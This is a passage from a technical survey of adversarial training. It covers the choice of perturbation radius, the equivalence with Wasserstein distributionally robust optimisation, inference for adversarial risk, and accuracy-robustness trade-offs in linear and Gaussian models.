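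Those who recommend a shrinking radius mostly accept this, because they want accurate estimates and predictions on clean data. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* lets δ fall like 1/√n when the aim is accuracy on clean data, but recommends a fixed radius, proportional to the attack radius, when the aim is defence.

Xie and Huo call γ = 1/2 the best choice for robustness as well when some coefficients are zero, since removing irrelevant inputs leaves the attacker less to exploit. This benefit is small when there are few inputs. In their linear simulation, the seven irrelevant inputs would add only about 0.056 to the ℓ1 norm of a least squares fit at n = 100, compared with 2.2 from the three relevant ones, and this addition disappears as n grows. With thousands of irrelevant inputs, the benefit could be substantial.

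*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* reports results for both choices on the Abalone dataset, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The scores are R², the share of the variance the model explains, and a negative score means the model does worse than always predicting the mean. The training radii apply to transformed features and the attack radii to the original inputs, so their values are not directly comparable.

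| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, r = 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Adversarial, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The shrinking rule did not lower the score on clean data and still gave considerable protection. The largest fixed radius was best only against the strongest attack, and it lowered the clean score by a third. But at a single sample size, a radius proportional to 1/√n is also a fixed number. On a dataset a hundred times larger, the rule would cut the radius to a tenth of its size, while the attacker could still move the inputs as far as before.

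## The radius as uncertainty about the data distribution

A training sample only approximates the distribution that produced it. Distributionally robust optimisation allows for this by minimising the worst expected loss over all distributions close to the sample. Let Pₙ be the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each of the n observations. The problem is

min over β of max{ E_P[L(x, y, β)] : W(P, Pₙ) ≤ δ },

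where W is a distance between distributions and the permitted distributions P form a ball of radius δ around Pₙ. For one choice of W, this problem is exactly adversarial training. The analyst can then set δ by the error in the sample instead of the reach of an attacker.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the cost of moving one distribution onto another. Think of each distribution as a pile of sand with total weight 1. A transport plan states how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The distance of order k is

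W_k(P, Q) = min over plans of (average of distanceᵏ)^(1/k),

where the average runs over all the sand, including any that stays put. At order ∞, only the longest journey counts, and the best plan makes that journey as short as possible.

Suppose a blood test reads 10 for people with a rare condition and 0 for everyone else. In a sample of 100 people, 3 have the condition, but 6% of the population does. To turn the sample distribution into the population distribution, 3% of the weight has to move from 0 to 10. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, the order-2 distance is √(0.03 × 100) ≈ 1.73, and the order-∞ distance is 10. If the sample instead differed from the population only because every reading was 0.3 too high, all three distances would be 0.3.

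*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the distance never decreases as the order increases, so the order-∞ ball is the smallest for a given δ.

### Adversarial training as the order-∞ case

Adversarial training changes inputs but not responses, so the matching distance gives any change in a response an infinite cost. With that convention,

(1/n) Σᵢ max{ L(xᵢ + Δ, yᵢ, β) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ } = max{ E_P[L(x, y, β)] : W∞(P, Pₙ) ≤ δ }.

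The proof has two steps:

1. Moving each observation by at most δ produces a distribution in the ball, so the right side is at least as large as the left.
2. Every distribution in the ball comes from a plan that moves no weight further than δ. The plan may split an observation's weight among many points, but the loss at each of them is at most the maximum within δ of that observation. The right side therefore cannot exceed the left.

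*Adversarial flows* (2024) proves the equivalence for perturbed inputs and fixed labels. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) credits an earlier version to Staib and Jegelka and applies it to poisoned training data. If someone has shifted each training input by up to δ, the clean data lie in the order-∞ ball of radius δ around the poisoned data. The adversarial loss on the poisoned data is then an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the clean data.

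### Limiting only the average movement

A ball of finite order lets some observations move further than δ if others move less. Suppose a linear model with squared error has residuals 0 and 2 on two observations, and δ‖β‖∗ = 1. At order ∞, each residual can grow by 1, so the worst mean squared error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5.

At order 2, the root mean square of the movements must not exceed δ. If observation i moves by tᵢ, its residual can grow to |eᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖∗. By the triangle inequality, the root mean square of the new residuals is at most that of the old ones plus δ‖β‖∗. The worst case reaches this bound by moving each observation in proportion to its residual, which gives

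(√MSE + δ‖β‖∗)²,

where MSE is the mean squared error on the training data. In the example, this is (√2 + 1)² = 5.83. The observation with residual 0 stays where it is, and the other moves by 1.41δ.

At order 1, the worst case is infinite. Moving 1% of the weight by 100δ uses the whole budget and adds at least 100 to the mean squared error, and moving a smaller share further adds even more. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) note that for the worst case to be finite, the order must be at least as high as the power at which the loss grows.

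*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) proves that, under ℓ∞ movements, minimising the order-2 worst case is the same as minimising √MSE + δ‖β‖₁, the square-root Lasso objective that Xu and colleagues obtained by limiting the error in each column of inputs. The paper also shows that, for logistic regression, the order-1 ball gives the average loss plus δ‖β‖∗, a penalty outside the loss. The order-∞ penalty shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. With a margin of 5 and δ‖β‖∗ = 1, it adds only 0.011 to the loss on an example. The order-1 penalty still adds 1, because an order-1 adversary can always move a tiny share of the weight far enough to reach the steep part of the loss.

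For smooth losses and small δ, Gao and colleagues show that the penalty at order k > 1 is approximately δ times

(average of ‖∇L‖∗^(k*))^(1/k*), with k* = k/(k − 1),

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the data. At order 2 this is the root mean square of the gradient norms. At order ∞ it is their plain average, as in the expansion of Xie and Huo. Adversarial training therefore penalises a few very sensitive observations less heavily than the square-root Lasso does at the same radius.

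### Choosing the radius by coverage

If the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss for every β at once. An analyst could therefore choose a δ that the distance between the sample and the true distribution rarely exceeds. But this distance shrinks slowly as the sample size n grows. For d-dimensional data, the order-1 distance falls as n^(−1/d), according to *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017), and *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves that no better rate holds in general. The rate is slow because balls of radius ρ around n observations fill a volume of at most a constant times nρᵈ, so they miss most of the population when ρ is much smaller than n^(−1/d). With 10 dimensions and 10,000 observations, n^(−1/d) is 0.40, and halving it takes 1,024 times as much data.

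Blanchet and colleagues avoid this rate by asking less of the ball. The analyst wants to know the true coefficients β*, which are only d numbers, and not the whole distribution. They therefore require the ball to contain some distribution for which β* is the best coefficient vector, whether or not that distribution is the true one. For squared error, β* is best under P when E_P[(y − xᵀβ*)x] = 0. The smallest radius that makes a given β best is

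Rₙ(β) = min{ W(P, Pₙ) : E_P[(y − xᵀβ)x] = 0 },

which they call the robust Wasserstein profile function. They set δ to the 95th percentile of Rₙ(β*), or another percentile if the analyst wants a different confidence level. The coefficient vectors that are best for at least one distribution in the ball then form a 95% confidence region for β*, and the robust estimate itself lies in this region.

Estimating the mean θ of a single variable shows where the faster rate comes from. The ball must contain a distribution with mean θ. Shifting every observation by θ − x̄, where x̄ is the sample mean, produces one with an average movement of |x̄ − θ|. The average movement cannot be smaller than the change in the mean, so the radius must be at least |x̄ − θ|. Since x̄ differs from θ by about σ/√n, the 95% radius is 1.96σ/√n.

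In linear regression with normal noise, Blanchet and colleagues derive an order-2 radius under ℓ∞ movements of

δ = √(π/(π − 2)) · q/√n ≈ 1.66q/√n.

Here q is the 95th percentile of the largest absolute entry of a normal vector with the same covariance as the inputs. For ten independent standard normal inputs, q is 2.80, so δ is 0.046 at n = 10,000, compared with the 0.40 above. The radius does not depend on the noise level, and with many inputs it grows only as √(log d/n). In the paper's experiments, the square-root Lasso performed about as well with this radius as with a cross-validated penalty.

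With the smaller ball, the worst-case loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true loss for every β. Instead, Blanchet and colleagues prove that, with a probability the analyst can choose, the lowest worst-case loss is within a constant times 1/√n of the lowest possible expected loss. With ℓ2 perturbations and few inputs, the radius that minimises average estimation error is of order 1/n, which is smaller than the coverage radius. The coverage radius is still of order 1/√n because it has to allow for unlucky samples.

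### Does the argument carry over to adversarial training?

Blanchet and colleagues work with finite orders, but their argument carries over to order ∞. For the mean, the cheapest plan shifts every observation equally, so the radius is the same at every order. In linear regression, a similar plan works if the noise ε is symmetric and independent of the inputs. Move an input vector by v if its residual at β* is positive and by −v if it is negative. This changes the average product of residual and input by v times the average absolute residual, plus terms of order 1/n. To cancel the sampling error Xᵀε/n, v needs a size of about

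‖Xᵀε‖/‖ε‖₁.

Under ℓ∞ movements, this is the ratio in the high-dimensional bounds of Ribeiro and colleagues and of Xie and Huo. In the example with ten inputs, its 95th percentile is about 0.035. Since the order-2 ball contains the order-∞ ball of the same radius, a radius of 0.035 is also enough at order 2, and the bound of 0.046 is somewhat larger than necessary.

Covering the true distribution is much harder at order ∞. The order-∞ distance is at least as large as the order-1 distance, so in general it cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/d). It may not shrink at all. In the blood test example, even with a million people, it stays at 10 unless the sample share exactly equals the true share. If the inputs are normally distributed, it is infinite, because part of the population lies arbitrarily far from every observation. *On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance*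 (2018) establishes a rate of convergence, but such results need conditions that exclude these cases.

Coverage also fails when a continuous response is held fixed by giving any change to it an infinite transport cost. Every distribution within a finite radius then contains only the responses in the sample. A sample of n people has at most n different responses, but the population has infinitely many, so no finite radius covers the true distribution at any order. The coverage argument can therefore justify a training radius on the grounds that it is large enough to make β* plausible, but not on the grounds that it is large enough to include the population distribution.

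### Sampling error and deliberate attack

An analyst may need to allow for both sampling error and an attack. By the triangle inequality, a radius equal to the sum of the two allowances covers both. Suppose the analyst is estimating a mean with σ = 1, and an attacker can shift all later readings by up to r = 0.5. With a 95% margin for sampling error, the radius is 0.5 + 0.196 for 100 observations and 0.5 + 0.020 for 10,000. As the sample grows, the radius approaches 0.5 rather than zero.

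The order-∞ ball matches an attacker who can alter every input a little, whereas sampling error often leaves a sample with too many or too few cases of some kind. In the blood test example, a healthy reading must change by at least 10 to indicate the condition. Adversarial training at δ = 0.3 therefore leaves the weight of the rare cases at 3%, while the order-1 ball of the same radius includes a distribution with the correct weight, 6%.

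*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) argues that most robust training methods ignore sampling error and that adversarial training can worsen the effects of this error. Networks that withstand attacks on their training data may fail under the same attacks on new data, a problem researchers call robust overfitting. The paper therefore recommends protecting against corruption and sampling error together.

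### Putting a price on movement

Optimising over distributions is often intractable or too expensive, as *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) notes. Duality makes the problem easier by replacing the shared budget with a price. At order 2, the worst-case loss equals

min over τ ≥ 0 of { τδ² + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of [L(z, yᵢ, β) − τ‖z − xᵢ‖²] },

where τ is the price per unit of squared distance. Once τ is fixed, the adversary can decide separately for each observation how far to move it. In the example with residuals 0 and 2, setting δ and ‖β‖∗ both to 1 gives a price of 1 + √2, and the formula returns 5.83 as before.

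Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, penalize perturbations instead of limiting the radius. They choose the penalty τ per unit of squared distance in advance, then train on the average, over observations, of the maximum of the loss minus the penalty. The squared radius is the average squared distance that the observations move under this penalty, so it is known only after training. Two models trained with the same τ can have different radii.

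A high enough price makes the search for the worst perturbation easy. The cost of moving rises with the square of the distance, and if it rises fast enough compared with the curvature of the loss, the bracket has a single peak that gradient steps can find. For a linear model with squared error and ℓ2 movements, this requires τ > ‖β‖₂², and the maximum is then

e² · τ/(τ − ‖β‖₂²),

so the adversary inflates every squared residual by the same factor. At a lower price, the maximum is infinite.

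The approach needs a loss that is smooth in the input. Many networks use ReLU units, which make them piecewise linear, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard. They use smooth units instead. On MNIST, with their chosen penalty on perturbations, the penalized loss had a single peak for 98% of the training images, and the network still classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly.

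They also derive a certificate of robustness. With high probability, the expected loss under every distribution within order-2 distance δ of the true distribution is at most

τδ² + average penalised loss on the sample + a term of order 1/√n.

This ball surrounds the true distribution instead of the sample, so the radius describes only attacks or later changes in the data. The last term accounts for sampling error. The certificate avoids the n^(−1/d) rate because the model has a finite number of parameters. However, the last term grows with the complexity of the model, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical uses. The single-peak guarantee also fails when the penalty on perturbations is small, which corresponds to large attacks. Against such attacks, their method did worse than other forms of adversarial training.

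### Why a hard radius makes the risk jump

A hard radius allows movement up to δ without penalty and forbids movement beyond it. Kim and Kwon (2026) show in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* that this creates a problem for statistical inference. They study classification where the classifier may assign any class probabilities at any point. The loss is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, and the adversarial risk is the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier can achieve.

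In their example, three equally likely classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The attacker can move each point by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1, which is just enough to bring all three to the origin. The classifier can then only guess, and the risk is 2/3. If the third point moves even slightly to the left, the attacker can make only the first two classes look alike, and the risk drops to 1/3. A sample can therefore be extremely close to the true distribution and still have a very different adversarial risk.

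Kim and Kwon replace the hard limit with a smooth transport cost, such as (distance/δ)ᵏ with k > 1, and subtract it from the loss that the attacker causes. As k grows, this cost approaches the hard limit at radius δ. For example, if two equally likely classes lie at points a distance 2s apart, the attacker can make them indistinguishable by moving both to the midpoint. This causes an error of 1/2 at a transport cost of (s/δ)ᵏ, so the risk is 1/2 − (s/δ)ᵏ, or zero if the cost exceeds 1/2.

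| s/δ | Hard radius | k = 10 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.151 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a smooth cost, the risk falls gradually as the classes move apart, but it is no longer an error rate. At s/δ = 0.5 and k = 2, the attacker still makes the classifier wrong half the time, and subtracting the attacker's cost leaves a risk of 0.25.

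### Central limit theorems for adversarial risk

The smooth cost allows Kim and Kwon to prove two central limit theorems. Xie and Huo had derived the limit distribution of the coefficients, whereas these results concern the risk itself. Write R(P) for the adversarial risk under a distribution P. In the first theorem,

√n(R(Pₙ) − E[R(Pₙ)]) → N(0, σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the optimal potential g(x, y), a function that measures how much a data point of class y at x contributes to the risk. The theorem describes how the risk computed from a sample varies around its average over samples. That average tends to lie below the true risk, because the best classifier for a sample also fits that sample's random variation. An interval based on this theorem alone could therefore be too optimistic.

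The second theorem removes this bias by adding random noise with a smooth density to the inputs, in both the sample and the population. The difference between the two noisy risks, multiplied by √n, is then approximately normal with mean zero. An estimate of its standard deviation gives a confidence interval for the population's risk. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 10,000 observations, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.006. This interval applies to noisy inputs and a smooth cost, so it doesn't directly bound the error under an attack with a hard radius.

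Both theorems require the optimal potential to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose inputs have densities on connected regions, as long as the attacker cannot make all the data indistinguishable. If the attacker can, adding a constant to g for one class and subtracting it from g for the other gives an equally good potential with a different variance, so the theorems no longer determine σ². With three or more classes, uniqueness remains an assumption.

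Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse a classifier fitted to the sample can be than the best robust classifier. This excess risk is at most a constant times the order-1 distance between the sample and the true distribution, so for d ≥ 3 the bound on its average falls only as n^(−1/d). Blanchet and colleagues avoid this rate because they estimate d coefficients, while Kim and Kwon allow any classifier. If the data lie in a bounded set of lower dimension, the rate depends on that dimension instead of the number of inputs.

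## Does a larger radius cost ordinary accuracy? Linear and Gaussian models

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually make more errors on clean images than ordinary classifiers do, and researchers disagree about why. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the data can make this loss of accuracy unavoidable for any classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, argues that the classifiers in use may be too simple. The amount of training data also matters, because shrinking the coefficients can improve accuracy when data are scarce but reduce it when they are plentiful. In linear and Gaussian models, one can separate these causes by calculating the clean error and the error under attack exactly.

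### One strong input and many weak ones

In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One strong input equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d inputs are weak. They are independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak input predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak inputs has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time.

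An attacker who can shift every input by r = 0.06 can turn the mean of each weak input from 0.03y into −0.03y. The average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong input is always −1 or +1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only the strong input keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this choice, whether it is linear or not. If its clean error is a, its accuracy under an attack of size 2η or more is at most 19a. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can thus have at most 19% accuracy under attack. The bound follows from three observations:

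1. After the attacker reverses the weak inputs, an example whose strong input is right looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose strong input is wrong.
2. Clean examples with a wrong strong input make up 5% of the data. A classifier with clean error a misclassifies at most a fraction a/0.05 of them.
3. The classifier gets an attacked example right only if it misclassifies the matching clean one. It therefore gets at most a fraction a/0.05 of the attacked examples with a right strong input, which are 95% of the total, and 0.95 × a/0.05 = 19a.

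The other 5% of attacked examples do not raise the bound, because classifying them correctly would require misclassifying ordinary clean examples, which uses up the error *a* much faster.

With unlimited data and η of at least 4/√d, a linear support vector machine trained in the ordinary way has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training makes both accuracies 95%. In the numerical example, switching from the weak inputs to the strong one lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 94.9 points. The switch improves overall accuracy once attackers alter about 5% of inputs.

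Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, and adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

### When a more flexible classifier avoids the cost

Nakkiran's example has only weak inputs. Each of n inputs equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the attacker can shift each input by r = 0.5. With 100,000 inputs, the sum of the products y·xᵢ averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 316, so the sign of the summed inputs almost always matches the label. The attacker can shift the sum by 50,000, which is enough to reverse its sign. But a classifier that first rounds each input to the nearer of −1 and +1 undoes the attack, so its error is equally tiny with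 and without one.

Linear classifiers cannot round. For those that simply add up some of the inputs, Nakkiran proves that

(error under attack) + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ is a positive constant that depends on r but not on n. Suppose the classifier adds up k inputs. It is wrong whenever all k of them are wrong, so its clean error is at least 0.49ᵏ. Under attack it is right only if the average of y·xᵢ over its inputs exceeds r, which happens with probability at most exp(−k(r − 0.02)²/2). Writing the second bound as a power of the first gives

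γ = (r − 0.02)²/(2 log(1/0.49)),

or about 0.16 at r = 0.5. (Nakkiran uses 0.01 instead of 0.02 for the average of y·xᵢ, which barely changes γ.) A clean error of 1% then implies an error under attack of at least 52%. For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, Nakkiran proves only that the error under attack stays above a positive constant.

Rounding works here because the inputs are binary, but robustness sometimes needs more than a simple cleaning step. In a second example of Nakkiran's, the label is a complicated function g of n bits. The inputs are the bits and one extra input, which equals r if the label is 1 and 0 otherwise. A classifier that uses the extra input makes no errors on clean data. An attacker with radius r can erase that input, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. Such a classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, but for some functions g it takes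 time exponential in n, which makes it too slow to use for large n.

The two papers are compatible. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack destroys information about the label that no other input carries, but in Nakkiran's examples the information remains, and the classifiers that lose ordinary accuracy are too simple to use it.

### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose a single input x is normal with variance 1 and has mean +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The classifier predicts "positive" when x exceeds a threshold c. An attacker with radius r below 1 moves positive examples down by r and negative examples up by r, so the class means become ±(1 − r).

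If the classes are equally large, the best threshold is halfway between the means, at 0, whatever r is. Training at any δ below 1 therefore gives the same classifier as ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Its error is 15.9% on clean inputs and 30.9% under an attack of r = 0.5, and no other classifier does better on either.

Now suppose that only 20% of examples are positive. At the best threshold, an attacked example is equally likely to come from either class. The positive density divided by the negative density at c is exp(2(1 − δ)c), and this ratio has to equal 4 to offset the difference in class size. The best threshold is therefore

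c = log 4/(2(1 − δ)).

| δ | Threshold | Clean error | Error under attack at r = δ | Error of the δ = 0 classifier under the same attack | Positive examples detected, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 0.924 | 11.6% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.386 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 20.8% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 2.773 | 19.2% | 20.0% | 27.2% | 4% |

Raising δ from 0 to 0.5 increases the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers the error under attacks of radius 0.5 from 20.8% to 18.6%. This reduces the average error only if attackers perturb more than about 53% of inputs. At δ = 0.25, the clean error rises and the error under attack falls by about 0.4 percentage points each, so the threshold is close to half.

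The loss of accuracy falls on the smaller class. At δ = 0.5 the classifier detects 35% of clean positive examples instead of 62%. Even under attack, it detects only 19% of them, compared with 42% for the ordinary classifier. Its total error is lower because it raises false alarms on 3% of negative examples instead of 12%. Someone screening for a rare disease might well prefer the ordinary classifier despite its higher total error.

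More data or a more flexible classifier would not help. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) prove in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that no classifier has a lower error under attack in this setting. In effect, an attacker enlarges each region where the classifier errs by adding every point within r of it. Among all regions with the same probability under a normal distribution, a half-line gains the least probability from this enlargement, so a single threshold is best. With several inputs and ℓ2 attacks, half-spaces have the same property, so the best classifier projects the inputs onto the line through the two class means and applies a threshold there.

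Given unlimited data, adversarial training with the logistic loss finds the best threshold. For a single input, subtracting δ|β| from every margin has the same effect as moving the class means towards each other by δ, so the result is the same as ordinary logistic regression on the moved classes, which gives c. For small δ, the threshold moves roughly in proportion to δ. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a bound of the same order for unrestricted classifiers with smooth boundaries.

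With three classes, a trade-off can arise even when the classes are equally common. When such classes are centred at −1, 0 and 1, the best ordinary classifier assigns the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 to the middle class and has a clean error of 41.1%. According to the formulas of Dobriban and colleagues, this classifier is also the best under attack, among those that give each class one interval, until the radius reaches about 0.089. Beyond that, the best classifier under attack never predicts the middle class, and its clean error rises to 43.9%. An attacker can push examples across both borders of the middle interval, so keeping that interval leads to a higher error under attack than dropping it once the radius passes this fairly small value.

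### Attacks that shift every input

Under ℓ∞ attacks, there can be a trade-off even when the two classes are equally large. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the class means are ±μ for a vector μ. The best ordinary classifier uses μ as its weights. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best robust linear classifier uses μ with each entry moved towards zero by δ, or set to zero if its absolute value is smaller than δ. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that non-linear classifiers cannot do better, even when the classes differ in size. Under ℓ2 attacks, all entries of μ shrink in the same proportion, so the weights keep their direction.

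For example, let one input have a mean of ±1 and 25 others a mean of ±0.3. The ordinary classifier uses all 26 and has a clean error of 3.6%, which rises to 34.9% under an attack of r = 0.3. Training at δ = 0.3 removes the 25 weak inputs, which raises the clean error to 15.9% but lowers the error under attack to 24.2%.

### The Pareto curve in linear regression

In regression, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, ask which pairs of standard and adversarial risk are possible at all. A pair is Pareto-optimal if no other coefficient vector lowers one risk without raising the other. The Pareto curve consists of all such pairs. One can trace it by minimising

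λ × (standard risk) + (adversarial risk)

for every λ ≥ 0. A large λ gives priority to clean inputs, and λ = 0 considers only attacked ones.

They assume independent standard normal inputs and an ℓ2 attacker who knows the response. This setup extends the earlier regression of Y on X to many inputs. Both risks depend only on the length of β and its distance from the true coefficients β*. For a given length, the β closest to β* minimises both risks, so every point on the curve comes from multiplying β* by a factor between 0 and 1. In their main example, the signal xᵀβ* and the noise have equal variance, and the attacker can shift the true model's prediction by half a standard deviation of the noise. If both risks are divided by the noise variance, the curve is the same as for the regression of Y on X at r = 0.5, with the factor in place of the slope.

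| Multiple of β* | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.048 |
| 0.9 | 1.010 | 1.934 |
| 0.8 | 1.040 | 1.851 |
| 0.7 | 1.090 | 1.796 |
| 0.6 | 1.160 | 1.766 |
| 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 |

Even with unlimited data, no linear model achieves both a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 1.758. But shrinking the coefficients by 20% gives about two thirds of the possible reduction in adversarial risk, with about a sixth of the full increase in standard risk. The last step, from 0.6 to 0.517 times the original coefficients, raises the standard risk by 0.073 and lowers the adversarial risk by only 0.008.

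### How the amount of data moves the achieved point

A model trained on a finite sample lies above the Pareto curve. Javanmard and colleagues calculate how far above by letting the number of observations n and the number of inputs p grow together while n/p stays fixed. The convex Gaussian minimax theorem lets them replace the random table of inputs with two random vectors. This reduces the training problem to an optimisation over five numbers, whose solution gives both risks. Simulations with 1,000 inputs match these predictions closely.

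For each n/p, varying δ with the attack radius fixed traces a curve of achieved risks. As n/p grows, this curve approaches the Pareto curve, and in the limit a suitable δ reaches any point on it. With fewer observations than inputs, small and moderate values of δ lower both the standard and the adversarial risk. This benefit shrinks once n/p is well above 1. At n/p = 10, the standard risk is almost flat near δ = 0 and then rises rapidly as δ increases.

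A simpler calculation with ordinary least squares shows why. When n exceeds p, its standard risk is about 1 + 1/(n/p − 1) in the same units, because sampling noise makes the coefficients too large. At n/p = 2 this risk is 2. Halving all the coefficients lowers it to 1.5 and lowers the adversarial risk at r = 0.5 from 4.10 to 2.32. At n/p = 10, the best uniform shrinkage lowers the standard risk only from 1.111 to 1.100. Adversarial training can therefore improve both risks when data are scarce, by removing noise from the coefficients.

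Tsipras and colleagues saw the same reversal in neural networks. Adversarially trained networks had higher clean accuracy than ordinary ones when trained on small samples of handwritten digits, but lower clean accuracy when trained on more. The small-sample benefit was weaker on photographs, perhaps because resistance to small pixel changes helps less with recognising objects than with recognising digits.

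### Exact results for classification

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) extends the method to linear classifiers of two Gaussian classes. The results depend on whether the training data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right with a margin above δ‖β‖∗, so that no attack within δ causes a training error.

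In large problems, the data are almost certainly robustly separable if the number of observations per input is below a critical value, and almost certainly not if it is above. The critical value falls as δ rises, because a larger margin is harder to achieve. For ℓ2 attacks, with unit variance and class means at distance 1 from the origin, the formula for this value gives about 3.7 observations per input at δ = 0 and 1.5 at δ = 0.5. With two observations per input, raising δ from 0 to 0.5 therefore means that separable data are no longer robustly separable.

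The norm determines what happens to clean accuracy:

- On robustly separable data, ℓ2 training has no effect on clean accuracy. Gradient descent settles on the direction with the largest smallest margin, and subtracting δ‖β‖₂ lowers the margins of all vectors of a given length equally. Under ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty also depends on direction, and clean accuracy falls.
- On non-separable data, ℓ2 training improves clean accuracy. ℓ∞ training improves it up to some radius and then lowers it, and this radius varies with the number of observations per input.

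With ℓ∞ attacks, these effects can occur in sequence as δ increases and the amount of data stays fixed. In one of their plots, clean accuracy falls, rises and then falls again. An analyst who tried only two or three radii could easily conclude that adversarial training always helps or always hurts.

Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, study adversarial training with the hinge loss, a very small ridge penalty and ℓ∞ attacks whose size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. Both the clean error and the error under attack fall as the number of observations per input increases, and the error under attack approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Averages over 20 simulations with 200 inputs agree with the theory.

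For ℓ2 attacks, Taheri and colleagues prove the stronger result that, as the number of observations per input goes to infinity, training at any δ between 0 and 1 gives the best possible error against any attack radius between 0 and 1. The class means in their model are at distance 1 from the origin. The result fits the calculation for two equally large classes, where the best classifier did not depend on the radius. In such a problem, δ matters only for reducing sampling noise, and the effect of a bad choice disappears as the number of observations per input grows.

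### Correlated inputs and shifted data

The trade-off under ℓ2 attacks can nearly disappear when many inputs reflect a few underlying quantities, as real inputs often do. The Gaussian examples with many inputs instead assumed independent noise. Suppose one underlying measurement follows the two-class model with 20% positive examples, and 100 inputs each record it exactly. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 can shift the average of the inputs by at most 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The best robust threshold is then 0.730 instead of 0.693, and the clean error rises by about 0.01 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for a single input. An ℓ∞ attacker with r = 0.5 can still shift every copy, and therefore their average, by the full 0.5, so the repetition gives no protection.

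The measured loss in accuracy also depends on the clean data used for testing. Suppose a classifier must tell water birds from land birds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs. The classifier receives one normal input for the bird and one for the background, each with mean ±1 and unit variance. A linear classifier that weights the two inputs equally is correct on 90.0% of new photographs of the same kind, but on only 71.1% if backgrounds match birds half the time. Halving the weight on the background gives 89.8% and 79.1%. A method that reduced the classifier's reliance on the background would therefore appear slightly harmful on the original data but very helpful on the shifted data.

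Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study how training on perturbed inputs affects accuracy on shifted data. Earlier work had found that adversarial training often increases reliance on misleading inputs such as the background. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified version, in which one classifier generates the perturbations and a second trains on the perturbed data. They find that ℓ∞ perturbations can improve accuracy on shifted data when the misleading input is only moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation is very strong, accuracy improves only if the genuine input separates the classes more easily than the misleading one. Experiments with standard adversarial training on simulated Gaussian data support these conclusions.

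The average values of the inputs suggest a reason. If 75% of backgrounds match, the background input averages 0.5 in the direction of the label, while the bird input averages 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25 lowers both averages by 0.25, so the ratio of the background's average to the bird's falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If 95% match, the ratio falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. If the background has the larger average, the perturbation lowers the bird's average by a larger proportion, so training on perturbed data can make the classifier rely on the background even more.

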